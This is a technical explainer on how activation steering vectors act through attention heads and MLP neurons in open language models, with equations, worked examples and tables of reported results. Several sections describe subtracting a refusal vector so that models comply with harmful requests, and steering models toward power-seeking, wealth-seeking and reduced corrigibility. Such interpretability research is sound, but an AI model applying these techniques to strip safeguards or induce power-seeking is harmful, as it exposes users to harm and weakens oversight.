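The steering vectors look like noise here when projected onto the vocabulary, yet several heads map them to words about prohibition and harm. This projection shows only what a steering vector $s$ would do on the direct output path, and a vector in a middle layer can work mainly through the components that read it. A head's matrices pick out part of $s$ and write it in a different direction, which may be much closer to the directions of particular words.

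In Qwen 3 8B, the steering vector is already interpretable from its own top tokens, which include "illegal", "unethical" and "prohibited", so splitting it by head adds less. The top tokens for one important head (layer 35, head 2) are mostly versions of "but" and "this" in several languages, and none relate to harm.

Subtracting $s$ to stop a refusal reverses the sign of every steering value vector. A head that added "forbidden" when $s$ was added to induce refusal now subtracts it.

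#### A head that works against the steering

Head 6 in layer 17 of Gemma (L17H6) has a strongly negative importance score, which means its output pushes the model away from the steered behaviour. Its top tokens are incoherent, but after Cheng and colleagues flipped the sign of its vector, the top tokens included words related to harm. The head suppresses these words, so it removes some of the content that other heads add.

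The study suggests that superposition, in which concepts overlap because a model represents more of them than it has dimensions, could explain this. A vector that has the right effect in some heads may then have the opposite effect in another. If so, removing the steering value vector from L17H6 alone should strengthen steering. The study does not report that test.

Something similar happens within a single layer of Qwen. In layer 22, head 4 writes towards "forbidden", "prohibited" and "illegal", while head 6 writes away from almost the same words, so the two heads partly cancel, at least for these words.

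#### What the word lists cannot prove

Cheng and colleagues hand-picked the words in their figures from each head's top 20 tokens, and they also print the full lists. The lists vary a great deal in quality. For head 1 in layer 16 of Gemma, about a dozen of the 20 tokens are forms of "prohibit", "forbid" or "prevent". For head 7 in layer 17, only "never" and "malignant" clearly fit, among tokens such as "ciudad" (Spanish for city) and "jButton" (a name from computer code). A reader who expects words about harm can probably find a few in many lists of 20 tokens.

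Head 1 in layer 16 gives synonyms of "forbidden" for all three Gemma vectors, although the vectors point in quite different directions. The vectors may share a component that this head reads, or the head may write towards these words for almost any input, in which case the words would describe the head more than the vector. A control that runs the vector for an unrelated behaviour through the same head would distinguish these explanations. Other heads are less consistent. Head 6 in layer 25 gives words about harm for two of the vectors, but no such words appear in the top 100 for the third.

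The logit lens also skips every layer between the head and the output. A steering value vector from layer 16 passes through nine more layers in Gemma, and their neurons and heads may respond to parts of it that have nothing to do with its top words. A head with an unreadable list of top words can therefore still affect the output through those later layers. Removing all the steering value vectors at once weakened steering a good deal, but that experiment does not show which of them were responsible or whether the readable ones contributed more than the others.

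### How the first write spreads

Suppose steering starts at the input to layer 16. The stream that enters layer 17 then carries $s$, the steering value vectors that layer 16's heads wrote, and whatever layer 16's MLP wrote in response. A head in layer 17 reads all of it through its value matrix. One part of its extra output is therefore a two-step term (leaving normalization aside):

$$\alpha\, s\, W_{OV}^{(16)}\, W_{OV}^{(17)}$$

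With eight heads per layer, as in Gemma, two neighbouring layers already produce 64 such terms. If only attention acted on the steering vector and every token had the same scale, each term would also be identical at every position, and the attention weights would drop out at every layer.

In practice, the steering change soon stops being the same at every token. Normalization scales it differently at each token, and MLP neurons respond to it according to what else the token's stream contains. If the attention weights change, each position also collects a different mix of the original content. How much of the steering change a head picks up then depends on which tokens it attends to.

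Sinii and colleagues measured this drift with vectors they had trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They added a vector at one layer, recorded how each token's stream changed at every later layer, and used cosine similarity to compare each token's change with the average. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity was at least 0.8 in the next layer, so the change was still almost uniform. The similarity then fell gradually, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was lowest in the middle layers.

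In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors added at different layers before the last produced similar changes at the final layer. The average changes from any two of these injection layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while the change from a vector added at the last layer had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the rest. The layers in between seem to turn different vectors into similar final changes. These measurements combine attention and MLPs, so they don't show how much attention contributes to this effect.

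The spread explains why the cumulative effect on values is larger than the direct one. In the refusal experiments, removing the steering value vectors caused on average about 73% as much loss as freezing the values, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that $s$ affects the values largely through the steering value vectors. That conclusion fits the average, but the share was only 36% for Qwen on harmless requests. Removing a steering value vector also removes later layers' responses to it, so the loss from removing these vectors includes some of the spread.

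The attribution scores support the same picture once we account for how many connections each source has. Attention heads are the source of 66% of the top connections in Llama 3.2 3B and 72% in Qwen 3 8B, while the steering layer is the source of only 10% and 8%. But heads supply over 95% of the available connections in both models, and the steering layer supplies about 0.5% or less. The steering layer therefore appears among the top connections about 19 times as often as chance would predict, so the first read of $s$ matters a great deal.

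### Which heads matter

Attention heads are involved in refusal steering at two stages. Before the steering layer, some heads write the refusal direction into the residual stream when the prompt contains a harmful request, which is why averaging activations yields a usable vector. After the steering layer, other heads read the added $s$ and pass it on. Evidence about one group doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

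Early work on Llama 2 7B Chat looked at the first group. Researchers ran the model on 16 harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and 16 similarly worded harmless ones, such as how to make a pie, then copied activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. The signal was strongest in a few heads in layers 5 to 10, at one formatting token at the end of the request. When they copied the outputs of six of these heads, the model offered to help with a pie but warned that it could not give a recipe with illegal ingredients. Doubling the heads' contribution made the model refuse outright.

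The average difference between each head's outputs on harmful and harmless requests gave similar directions for all six heads. The mean of these directions worked as a steering vector. Adding it to the residual stream at that token made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppressed refusal. The work used one prompt format and a few example replies, so it showed that such heads exist but not how reliably they control refusal.

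*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, a later study of four open models, also found a large role for attention layers, which supplied most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. The contributions of the MLPs were more spread out, and some of them opposed refusal. Keeping 28–48% of the upstream attention and MLP components preserved 88–101% of the steering effect, while the remaining components largely failed to produce refusals. Even 28% of the components is a large share, so this mechanism is much less concentrated than one made up of six heads.

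#### Choosing heads from whole replies

Most of these searches judge a head by its effect on one token, such as "Sorry". Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, judged heads by complete replies instead, because a property like writing in verse does not depend on any single word. Their method uses pairs of prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", with the model's own reply to each. For one head at a time, they replace its output on the prose prompt with its output on the verse prompt, and compute

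$$\mathrm{IE} = \log p(r_{\text{verse}}) - \log p(r_{\text{prose}})$$

where $p(r)$ is the probability that the altered model, still given the prose prompt, would write the whole reply $r$. Heads that favour the verse reply most rank highest. The researchers then steer only the top-ranked heads, in most cases by adding a difference-in-means vector to each head's own output or by replacing that output with a scaled average.

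This method of choosing heads was tested on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A judge model counted a reply as a success only if it showed the intended property, stayed on topic and read fluently. Heads chosen by the method gave a success rate of 40%, averaged over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, and over all models, tasks and steering methods. Heads chosen by linear probes (classifiers trained to detect the property in a head's output) gave 34%, and heads chosen at random gave 27%. Choosing heads by the effect of deleting them gave 26%, no better than random choice, so the heads that a model needs for a distinction are not necessarily good places to steer.

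The advantage also depends on the task. With difference-in-means vectors in Qwen1.5 14B, refusal reached 46% with the chosen heads and 25% with random ones. For sycophancy, the figures were 78% and 64%, and steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time. In OLMo 2 13B, probes did slightly better than the new method on refusal, at 58% against 55%.

In Qwen1.5, steering every head at once at the lowest strength succeeded at least 94% of the time on all three tasks. Doubling the strength reduced the success rate for refusal to 6%, so steering every head leaves much less room for error in choosing the strength. Still, a high rank shows only that a head is a good place to intervene, not that the concept is represented only there. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accept that steering concepts this simple may not require selecting heads, but they expect selection to matter more for finer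 or combined goals.

Their ranking also comes from an unsteered model that reads two different prompts. The heads that pass on the difference between those prompts may not be the ones that respond strongly to an $s$ added to the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues score heads in the steered model, which is more relevant to how steering spreads, but only for refusal.

#### One head or several

The clearest result for a single head comes from the reasoning vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector lost part of its benefit when they added it after the last block's attention. Adding it to the value projection of one head ($V_1$) recovered the lost benefit, but adding it to any other head's value projection, or to any single head's query or key, did not. Because the head writes the same vector at every position, its contribution amounts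 to a second steering vector added just before the last MLP. They tested this by training a new vector at that point, and it matched the original with a mean accuracy of 38.8%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the benefit, and no single head accounted for the rest, which suggests that several heads contribute together. In this model too, a vector trained to be added after attention did as well as the original, so a fixed vector may also be able to replace the heads' combined contribution.

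Ranking heads one at a time can miss those that work together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that, in activation patching generally, interactions between components can make a ranking depend on the prompt, and some mechanisms appear only when a researcher tests combinations. Both the early search in Llama 2 and the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose heads by their individual effects.

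We should not expect the value path to dominate in every task. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) divided the contribution of heads in unsteered models among queries, keys and values. They ran each head with all eight combinations of normal and altered inputs to the three projections, and averaged how much each projection added. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "Bob gave a bottle to" with the right name from earlier in the text. The heads that copy the name to the output depended mostly on their queries, and the heads that help rule out the wrong name depended mostly on their keys. This task requires the model to select one token among several. By contrast, steering every token with the same vector puts the relevant content everywhere, so a head can pick it up without selecting a particular token.

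## How steering changes where attention looks

When every token carries $\alpha s$, each attention score gains three new terms. Multiplying out the score shows what they are (leaving out normalization and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$):

$$(h_i + \alpha s)W_{QK}(h_j + \alpha s)^\top = \underbrace{h_i W_{QK} h_j^\top}_{\text{old score}} + \underbrace{\alpha\, s W_{QK} h_j^\top}_{\text{query shift}} + \underbrace{\alpha\, h_i W_{QK} s^\top}_{\text{key shift}} + \underbrace{\alpha^2 s W_{QK} s^\top}_{\text{constant}}$$

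The query shift comes from the $s$ in the attending token's query, and the key shift comes from the $s$ in the key of the token it attends to. Of the three new terms, only the query shift contains $h_j$, so only it can differ between the tokens a head can attend to.

### Why the key shift cancels

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Adding 3 to every score multiplies every result and the sum by $e^3$, which cancels. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 therefore give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0: 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 2 to only the last of the scores 2, 1 and 0 changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

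When every token carries the same steering vector, the key shift and the constant add the same amount to all of an attending token's scores, so they cancel in the softmax. The query shift gives each token $j$ a bonus or penalty that depends on its key. This term does not contain $h_i$, so it is the same for every token that attends to $j$, and steering shifts attention across the whole text towards the same few tokens.

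How much steering shifts each reading token's attention depends on its scores before steering. If they were 10, 1 and 0, adding 2 to the third would still leave over 99.9% of the attention on the first token. A change that redirects attention in a head with similar scores across tokens can therefore have little effect in a head where one token scores much higher than the rest.

*DISCO* writes the change as a ratio. If $r$ is the vector that steering adds to the query (for a residual-stream vector, $r = sW_Q$), the new weights $a'$ satisfy

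$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a'_{ij'}} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ij'}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})\right)$$

In the example, the bonus of 2 multiplies the third token's weight relative to the first's by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Doubling the strength squares this factor, to about 55, and the weights become 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. A modest increase in strength can therefore change attention a lot.

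### Where the cancellation fails

The key shift cancels exactly only if it is the same for every token the head can read. The table applies several shifts to our scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Source of the shift | Added to the three scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Key shift, same for all tokens | 3, 3, 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Query shift | 0, 0, 2 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |
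| Key shift with normalization | 3, 2.4, 1.2 | 0.82, 0.16, 0.02 |
| Key shift with rotary encoding | 1.5, 2.6, 3 | 0.37, 0.41, 0.22 |
| Key shift, only the third token steered | 0, 0, 3 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 |

Because of normalization, the same $s$ enters each key at a different scale. The fourth row uses the scales of 1, 0.8 and 0.4 from the earlier example and keeps the old scores fixed, although normalization would rescale them too. Cheng and colleagues include these scales in their expansion and note that each of the three new terms has rank one, meaning it is a number for the reading token multiplied by a number for the token it reads. Leaving position encoding aside, the vector can make a token draw more attention in general, but it cannot directly pair a particular reading token with a particular token to read.

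Rotary position encoding, which Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use to represent word order, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The same added vector therefore points in a different direction in each key. In the fifth row, the query comes from the third token, and the shift lies in a pair of entries that rotates 30 degrees per token. Real heads have many such pairs, which rotate at different speeds. The angle of the slow pairs barely changes between neighbouring tokens, so much of their shift still cancels.

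*DISCO* leaves rotary encoding out of its derivation and calls the changes needed to include it minor. They are minor if the researcher adds the vector to the keys after rotation, because every key then receives the same addition. A vector added to the residual stream always enters before the rotation, so what it adds to each key depends on the token's position.

When only some positions are steered, the key shift no longer cancels. If the vector is added to one prompt token and a later, unsteered token attends to it, the query shift and the constant vanish because the later token's query contains no $s$. The key shift doesn't cancel because it changes only the steered token's score. Depending on its sign, heads attend more or less to that token, which changes the steered share and so how much of the vector's content they pick up.

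The cancellation weakens with depth, even when the researcher steers every token. Sinii and colleagues found that the changes reaching later layers already differ from token to token. The resulting changes to the keys therefore differ too.

### Steering queries and values separately

*DISCO* uses this algebra to narrow down what to steer inside a head. Its first proposition shows that adding the same vector to all of a head's keys doesn't change its attention, so only queries and values remain as targets. In tests with simple classifiers trained to detect a behaviour from activations inside each head, keys, queries and values each separated the examples well in more heads than the head outputs did. A head's keys can therefore encode a concept clearly even though steering them uniformly has no effect.

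The second proposition concerns a vector added to the normalized input of an attention layer. Queries and values are linear projections of that input, so their difference-in-means vectors are the input's difference-in-means vector multiplied by $W_Q$ and $W_V$, respectively. Steering the input with strength $\alpha$ has exactly the same effect as steering queries and values with strength $\alpha$ each. Steering them directly allows a different strength for each.

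The researchers tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A judge model scored from 1 to 4 how strongly replies showed power-seeking, wealth-seeking or corrigibility. The corrigibility questions were meant to draw out less helpful, honest or harmless behaviour. For these three behaviours, the researchers capped steering strength at the point where 3% of replies became ungrammatical or incoherent. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with both multiple-choice and free-form answers. The table shows the results for Llama.

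| What the vector changes | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility | Correct, multiple choice | Truthful and informative, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 72.0% | 46.1% |
| Queries | 2.54 | 2.05 | 3.29 | 84.4% | 65.8% |
| Values | 2.98 | 2.43 | 2.93 | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 2.25 | 2.99 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Queries and values, separate strengths | 3.11 | 2.47 | 3.49 | 84.4% | 80.7% |

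Steering only the queries, which changes where heads look, can change behaviour, but steering the values had a larger effect on power-seeking, wealth-seeking and free-form answers. In Gemma, the gap was narrower for free-form answers but wider for power-seeking and wealth-seeking. Query steering raised Gemma's power-seeking from 1.62 to 1.73, while value steering raised it to 2.57.

Steering queries worked better than steering values on multiple choice in both models. *DISCO* suggests that this is because a multiple-choice prompt contains both the right and the wrong answer, so a head can improve its output by attending more to one of them. This fits the algebra, since within a head, query steering can only reweight what the tokens already contain, while value steering adds content that may not be in any token.

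Queries could also be steered with much larger vectors, three to eight times the strength at which steering values began to degrade replies. The limit for the attention input was close to the limit for values. When a single strength applies to both queries and values, the values reach their limit first, so the queries are steered less than they could be on their own. A vector in the residual stream also changes queries and values together, so the same thing probably happens there. This may partly explain why freezing the attention weights weakens refusal steering so little.

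### What rerouting does to other abilities

A check for grammar and coherence would miss a model that writes well but has stopped using the facts in its prompt. Luo and colleagues looked for this kind of damage by steering Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with query vectors and giving them unrelated tasks. They start from the change in one token's score relative to another's:

$$\delta_{ij} - \delta_{ij'} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})$$

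Here $\delta_{ij}$, the exponent in the ratio above, is the amount steering adds to the score between reading token $i$ and token $j$. If $r$ is perpendicular to the difference between two keys, steering does not change the balance of attention between those two tokens.

For each head, the researchers defined the focus tokens as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the head's attention without steering, and the tail tokens as the rest. Attention is usually concentrated, with fewer than 30 tokens receiving 80% of it in texts of about 250 tokens. The researchers then measured how much of a head's total attention the focus tokens lost under steering.

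On ordinary tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension, a power-seeking vector at strength 4 reduced attention to the focus tokens by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases. The reduction was at least 25 points in 10% of cases. A case is one head at one step of generation. The figures for prompts about power were similar, at 29% and 8%. Such losses became more common as the strength increased.

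The steered model sometimes claimed that information given in the prompt was missing. For example, one word problem states that a pizza delivery costs $15 and asks for the total with a tip of one fifth. The model answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 such problems at strength 5, it wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11% of replies, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. We would expect this if heads read less from the numbers in the prompt, though the replies alone do not show which tokens the heads read.

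### Removing only the harmful shift

One remedy would be to remove every component of the query vector that changes the attention weights. Luo and colleagues tried to do this by projecting out the directions along which a head's keys vary most. The model's other abilities recovered, but most of the steering effect disappeared, even when the removed directions accounted for only 20% of the variance in the keys. This is expected, because a query vector can change a head's output only by changing its attention weights.

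Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes only the part that moves attention between focus and tail tokens:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and find each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. Take pairs of a focus token $a$ and a tail token $b$, and average the products of their key differences: $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a - k_b)^\top (k_a - k_b)\big]$.
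3. Find the directions that account for 90% of $\Sigma$, collect them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and remove them from the query vector: $\tilde r = r - r\,UU^\top$.
4. Rank the heads by $r\Sigma r^\top / \lVert r\rVert^2$, which measures how strongly the vector disturbs the balance between focus and tail tokens. Use $\tilde r$ in the top 20% of heads and the original $r$ in the others.

For example, an attention head might have two-dimensional keys, with (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) for its focus tokens A and B and (0, 0) for its tail token C. The unsteered query is (1.5, 0), and the steering vector adds (−1.5, 1) to it, with the steering strength and $\sqrt{d_h}$ set to 1. The key differences between focus and tail tokens lie mostly along the first axis, which accounts for 94% of $\Sigma$, so SKOP removes the steering vector's component along that axis and adds only (0, 1).

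| Query | Scores for A, B, C | Attention weights for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, (1.5, 0) | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
| Full vector, (0, 1) | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 |
| SKOP, (1.5, 1) | 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 |

Both vectors make the head attend to A about 2.7 times as much as to B. The full vector also moves nearly a third of the head's attention to C, and SKOP avoids this. Luo and colleagues think SKOP keeps most of its steering effect by redistributing attention among focus tokens, but they have not tested this directly.

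#### How much ability SKOP preserves

The next table compares SKOP with three other places to add a vector in Llama 3.1 8B. The last column averages scores on tests of instruction following, science questions, common sense and math word problems.

| Where the vector is added | Power-seeking | Truthful and informative, free-form | Mathematics | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.83 | 46.1% | 75.2% | 59.6% |
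| Residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 81.6% | 10.2% | 16.9% |
| Queries | 2.55 | 66.1% | 22.5% | 26.6% |
| Queries, with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9% | 66.6% | 55.5% |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP keeps over 95% of the effect of ordinary query steering and makes the loss of other abilities five to seven times smaller. Averaged over the four tests, the loss is about eight times smaller for Llama and four to five times smaller for Gemma. Methods that steer the residual stream or the attention input still reach higher scores on some behaviours.

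A weaker vector would also do less damage. To test whether this explains SKOP's gain, the researchers shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to the length they have after projection but kept their direction. Truthfulness was almost the same, at 64.5% with the shortened vectors and 64.1% with SKOP. The average score on common sense and mathematics was 36.4% with the shortened vectors and 62.6% with SKOP, so the gain comes from removing particular directions.

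They also added the two parts of each vector separately, to the high-risk heads only:

| Part of the vector added | Truthful and informative | Common sense and mathematics | Cases where focus tokens lost 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 72.9% | |
| Whole vector | 54.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5% | 66.9% | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8% | 54.5% | 33.4% |
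| Removed part, scaled to the kept part's length | 52.3% | 28.2% | 56.5% |

The part that SKOP keeps gives 88% of the gain in truthfulness with 21% of the loss in ability. The removed part can also steer once it is scaled up, but it does far more damage. So moving attention to tail tokens can change behaviour, but most of the change does not require it.

#### Long texts

Rerouting should do more harm in long texts, because a head's focus tokens compete with more tail tokens. Suppose one token scores 12 points above every other token. It receives 99% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens and 91% among 16,000. If steering reduces the gap to 10 points, these shares fall to 96% and 58%.

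Luo and colleagues tested this with a retrieval task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to find a fact hidden in a long filler text. They steered the model to put its whole reply in quotation marks and measured both abilities:

| Measure | Steering | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct retrieval | None | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| | Queries | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
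| | Attention input | 98.3% | 79.9% | 55.7% |
| | Queries, with SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply in quotation marks | Queries | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| | Attention input | 89.6% | 74.9% | 65.8% |
| | Queries, with SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |

SKOP steers slightly less well than the other methods in short texts and better in long ones. With SKOP, retrieval at 16,000 tokens is still nearly ten points below the unsteered model's. The experiment covers one model and one formatting instruction, so we don't know whether a behaviour such as refusal would fade in the same way.

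### Why freezing attention can still cost so little

These results are compatible with the refusal experiments, where freezing the attention weights barely weakened steering. A query vector can affect a head only by changing its attention weights, whereas a vector in the residual stream also changes values, MLP inputs and the final output directly. If those direct changes produce refusal, freezing the attention weights will not remove it, even if the vector also reroutes a lot of attention.

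The attention changes caused by residual steering may therefore be mostly a side effect that harms other abilities more than it helps produce the behaviour. For refusal, freezing attention weakens steering only slightly, which suggests that these changes contribute little to the behaviour. For query vectors, SKOP shows that certain attention shifts cause much of the damage to other abilities and little of the steering.

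None of these experiments tests whether steering damages a model's abilities by rerouting its attention. Luo and colleagues leave residual steering to future work. Cheng and colleagues scored only whether the replies bypassed refusal, so their test would miss a model that complied but ignored half the facts in the request. A direct test would steer the residual stream with the attention weights frozen and measure mathematics and retrieval alongside the steered behaviour. If rerouting causes the damage, these abilities should recover while the steered behaviour remains.

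They might not recover fully. In the retrieval task, steering the attention input did more damage than steering queries alone, even though it probably moves the queries less, so some of the harm may come through the values. The poor mathematics score from steering the residual stream, 14.0%, could likewise come from any of the routes by which that steering acts.

Steering can also act mainly through attention weights when the task depends on finding the right token. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. The researchers steered two such models on tasks that require following links from one item to another, then swapped attention weights between steered and unsteered runs while each run kept its own values. In Ouro, a looped language model, the unsteered run got none of 256 questions right. With the steered run's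 attention weights, it got 248 right, close to the 251 under full steering. The steered run got none right with the unsteered run's attention weights.

In the second model, swapping the steered run's attention weights into the unsteered run raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under full steering. The reverse swap lowered the steered run's accuracy to 68.1%, so steering must also act through other routes in this model. Swapping in both directions tests whether the attention weights are sufficient as well as necessary, whereas the refusal experiments tested only necessity. Following links requires a model to read one particular item at each step, while a refusal may not depend on any single token. This would explain why the same kind of intervention gives such different results.

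## How MLP neurons respond to the added direction

In the refusal experiments, removing $s$ from the MLP inputs weakened steering about as much as removing the steering value vectors did. A head's value projection maps $s$ to the same output at every token, but a neuron's response to $s$ depends on the steering strength and the token.

### The algebra of a gated neuron

The neurons in the earlier formula have one reading direction each. Llama and Gemma models use gated neurons, which have two. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes each neuron by a gate direction, an input direction and an output direction. If $x$ is the normalized stream at one token, the neuron computes two dot products,

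$$G = x \cdot w^{\mathrm{gate}}, \qquad I = x \cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}$$

and adds $\mathrm{Swish}(G)\, I\, w^{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream. The function $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. The gate value $G$ therefore works like a switch, and the sign of the input value $I$ decides whether an open neuron writes along its output direction or against it. Gemma models use a similar curve in place of Swish.

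Adding $\alpha s$ to $x$ shifts both dot products (leaving out normalization again), so the neuron's output becomes

$$\mathrm{Swish}(G + \alpha \Delta_G)\,(I + \alpha \Delta_I), \qquad \Delta_G = s \cdot w^{\mathrm{gate}}, \quad \Delta_I = s \cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}$$

The two shifts depend only on $s$ and the neuron's weights, so a researcher can compute them for every neuron without running a prompt. The neuron's output also depends on $G$ and $I$, which come from the text.

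When the gate is wide open, Swish hardly changes its input, and the steering vector changes the neuron's output by roughly

$$\alpha\,(\Delta_G I + \Delta_I G) + \alpha^2 \Delta_G \Delta_I$$

The part in brackets multiplies the vector's shifts by the token's own values, so the same vector has a different effect at each token. The last part is the same at every token with an open gate, but it grows with the square of the steering strength. This growth has no limit because Swish keeps rising with its input, a property that *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls an open positive tail.

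If $s$ is perpendicular to the gate direction, $\Delta_G$ is zero, so the vector cannot switch the neuron on. It changes the neuron's output only at tokens whose own content already opens the gate.

### One neuron at three strengths

Suppose a neuron has $\Delta_G = 2$ and $\Delta_I = 0.5$. The table shows how much it writes at three tokens in the same text, each with different gate and input values.

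| Strength | Token A: $G=-4$, $I=1$ | Token B: $G=-4$, $I=-2$ | Token C: $G=2$, $I=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.07 | 0.14 | 1.76 |
| 1 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 5.89 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.97 |
| 3 | 4.40 | −0.88 | 19.99 |

At token A, the gate value starts at −4 and rises by 2 for each unit of strength, so it reaches zero at strength 2. The neuron outputs almost nothing up to that point and switches on at strength 3. A researcher who tested only the two lower strengths at this token would conclude that the neuron does not respond to the vector.

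Token B has the same gate value, and the neuron switches on at the same strength, but the input value is still negative, so the neuron writes in the opposite direction. At token C, the gate is already open, and the output rises from the start.

The value path behaves much more simply. Normalization aside, a head adds exactly three times as much at strength 3 as at strength 1, and it adds the same amount at A, B and C. The contrast does not depend on using a strong vector. For a very small $\alpha$, the neuron's output changes by

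$$\alpha\,\big(\mathrm{Swish}'(G)\,\Delta_G\, I + \mathrm{Swish}(G)\,\Delta_I\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Swish}'$ is the slope of the curve. This is proportional to the strength, as on the value path, but it still contains $G$ and $I$.

A neuron always writes along the same line, so the token affects only the size and sign of its output. An MLP layer adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons, and each token activates a different set, so the layer's output points in different directions for different tokens. This contributes to the drift across layers described earlier.

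Some neurons may also undo part of the steering. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts neurons into six classes by how their three weight vectors align. One class, depletion neurons, removes the gate direction from the stream. If $s$ resembles the gate direction of such a neuron, adding $s$ would open the gate, and the neuron would then remove some of $s$. The classification uses only the weights, so it doesn't measure how often steering triggers this removal.

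### Vectors trained to improve reasoning

Sinii and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of how a single block processes a steering vector. They trained their vectors by reinforcement learning, starting each vector at zero and keeping the model's weights fixed. The model writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem, an automatic checker scores them, and a gradient step adjusts the vector to make answers that score above the average for their problem more likely.

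Each training run produced one vector for one layer. The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, first when the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities and then when it always takes the most probable token.

| What training changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most probable | Llama 3.1 8B, sampled | Llama 3.1 8B, most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
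| Nothing | 14.3% | 24.8% | 11.7% | 21.5% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 46.0% | 26.4% | 28.4% |
| Vector at layer 16 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.1% | 41.8% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 39.6% | 20.1% | 23.1% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 38.7% | 14.7% | 21.6% |

With sampling, a model with a single well-placed vector scores within a few points of one with all its weights retrained. But both untrained models also gain about ten points without random sampling, so some of the vectors' gains in the sampled columns may come from making the model's choices less random rather than from better reasoning.

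#### The last layer supplies a word

Qwen's last-layer vector mostly promotes "To" as the first word of the answer. Its cosine similarity with that token's unembedding direction was 0.37.

Sinii and colleagues then added the word "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the last-layer vector's benefit in Qwen thus comes from a better opening word.

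The Llama vector was less specific. Its best match was "final", at only 0.12, and it mainly raised the probability of "Step" as the first token. When the model always took the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because a fixed vector also changes later tokens, where it does not help.

#### The second-to-last layer and the final MLP

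Sinii and colleagues' tests on the final block included skip-attention, which adds the second-to-last layer's vector after the block's attention, and skip-layer, which adds it after the block's MLP.

Skip-attention kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Attention supplied the rest, through one head's values in Qwen and probably through several heads in Llama.

The skip-layer result helps to separate the MLP's effect from that of the direct output path. In Llama, this result was close to that of the last-layer vector, which improves sampled accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 8.4 for the vector at the second-to-last layer. The direct output path therefore accounts for roughly 36% of the gain. Since 70% of the gain remains with skip-attention, the final MLP adds about 34% and attention accounts for the other 30%.

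In Qwen, the skip-layer result was again comparable to the last-layer vector, which gains 15.1 points against the full gain of 22.6. If the match is close, the direct output path alone could supply about two thirds of the gain, with the MLP and attention sharing the rest. Sinii and colleagues say in their introduction that the effect runs almost entirely through the MLP, which seems too strong because skip-attention also leaves the direct output path open. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, the two Qwen vectors score 39.6% and 38.7%, so the last block then adds almost nothing.

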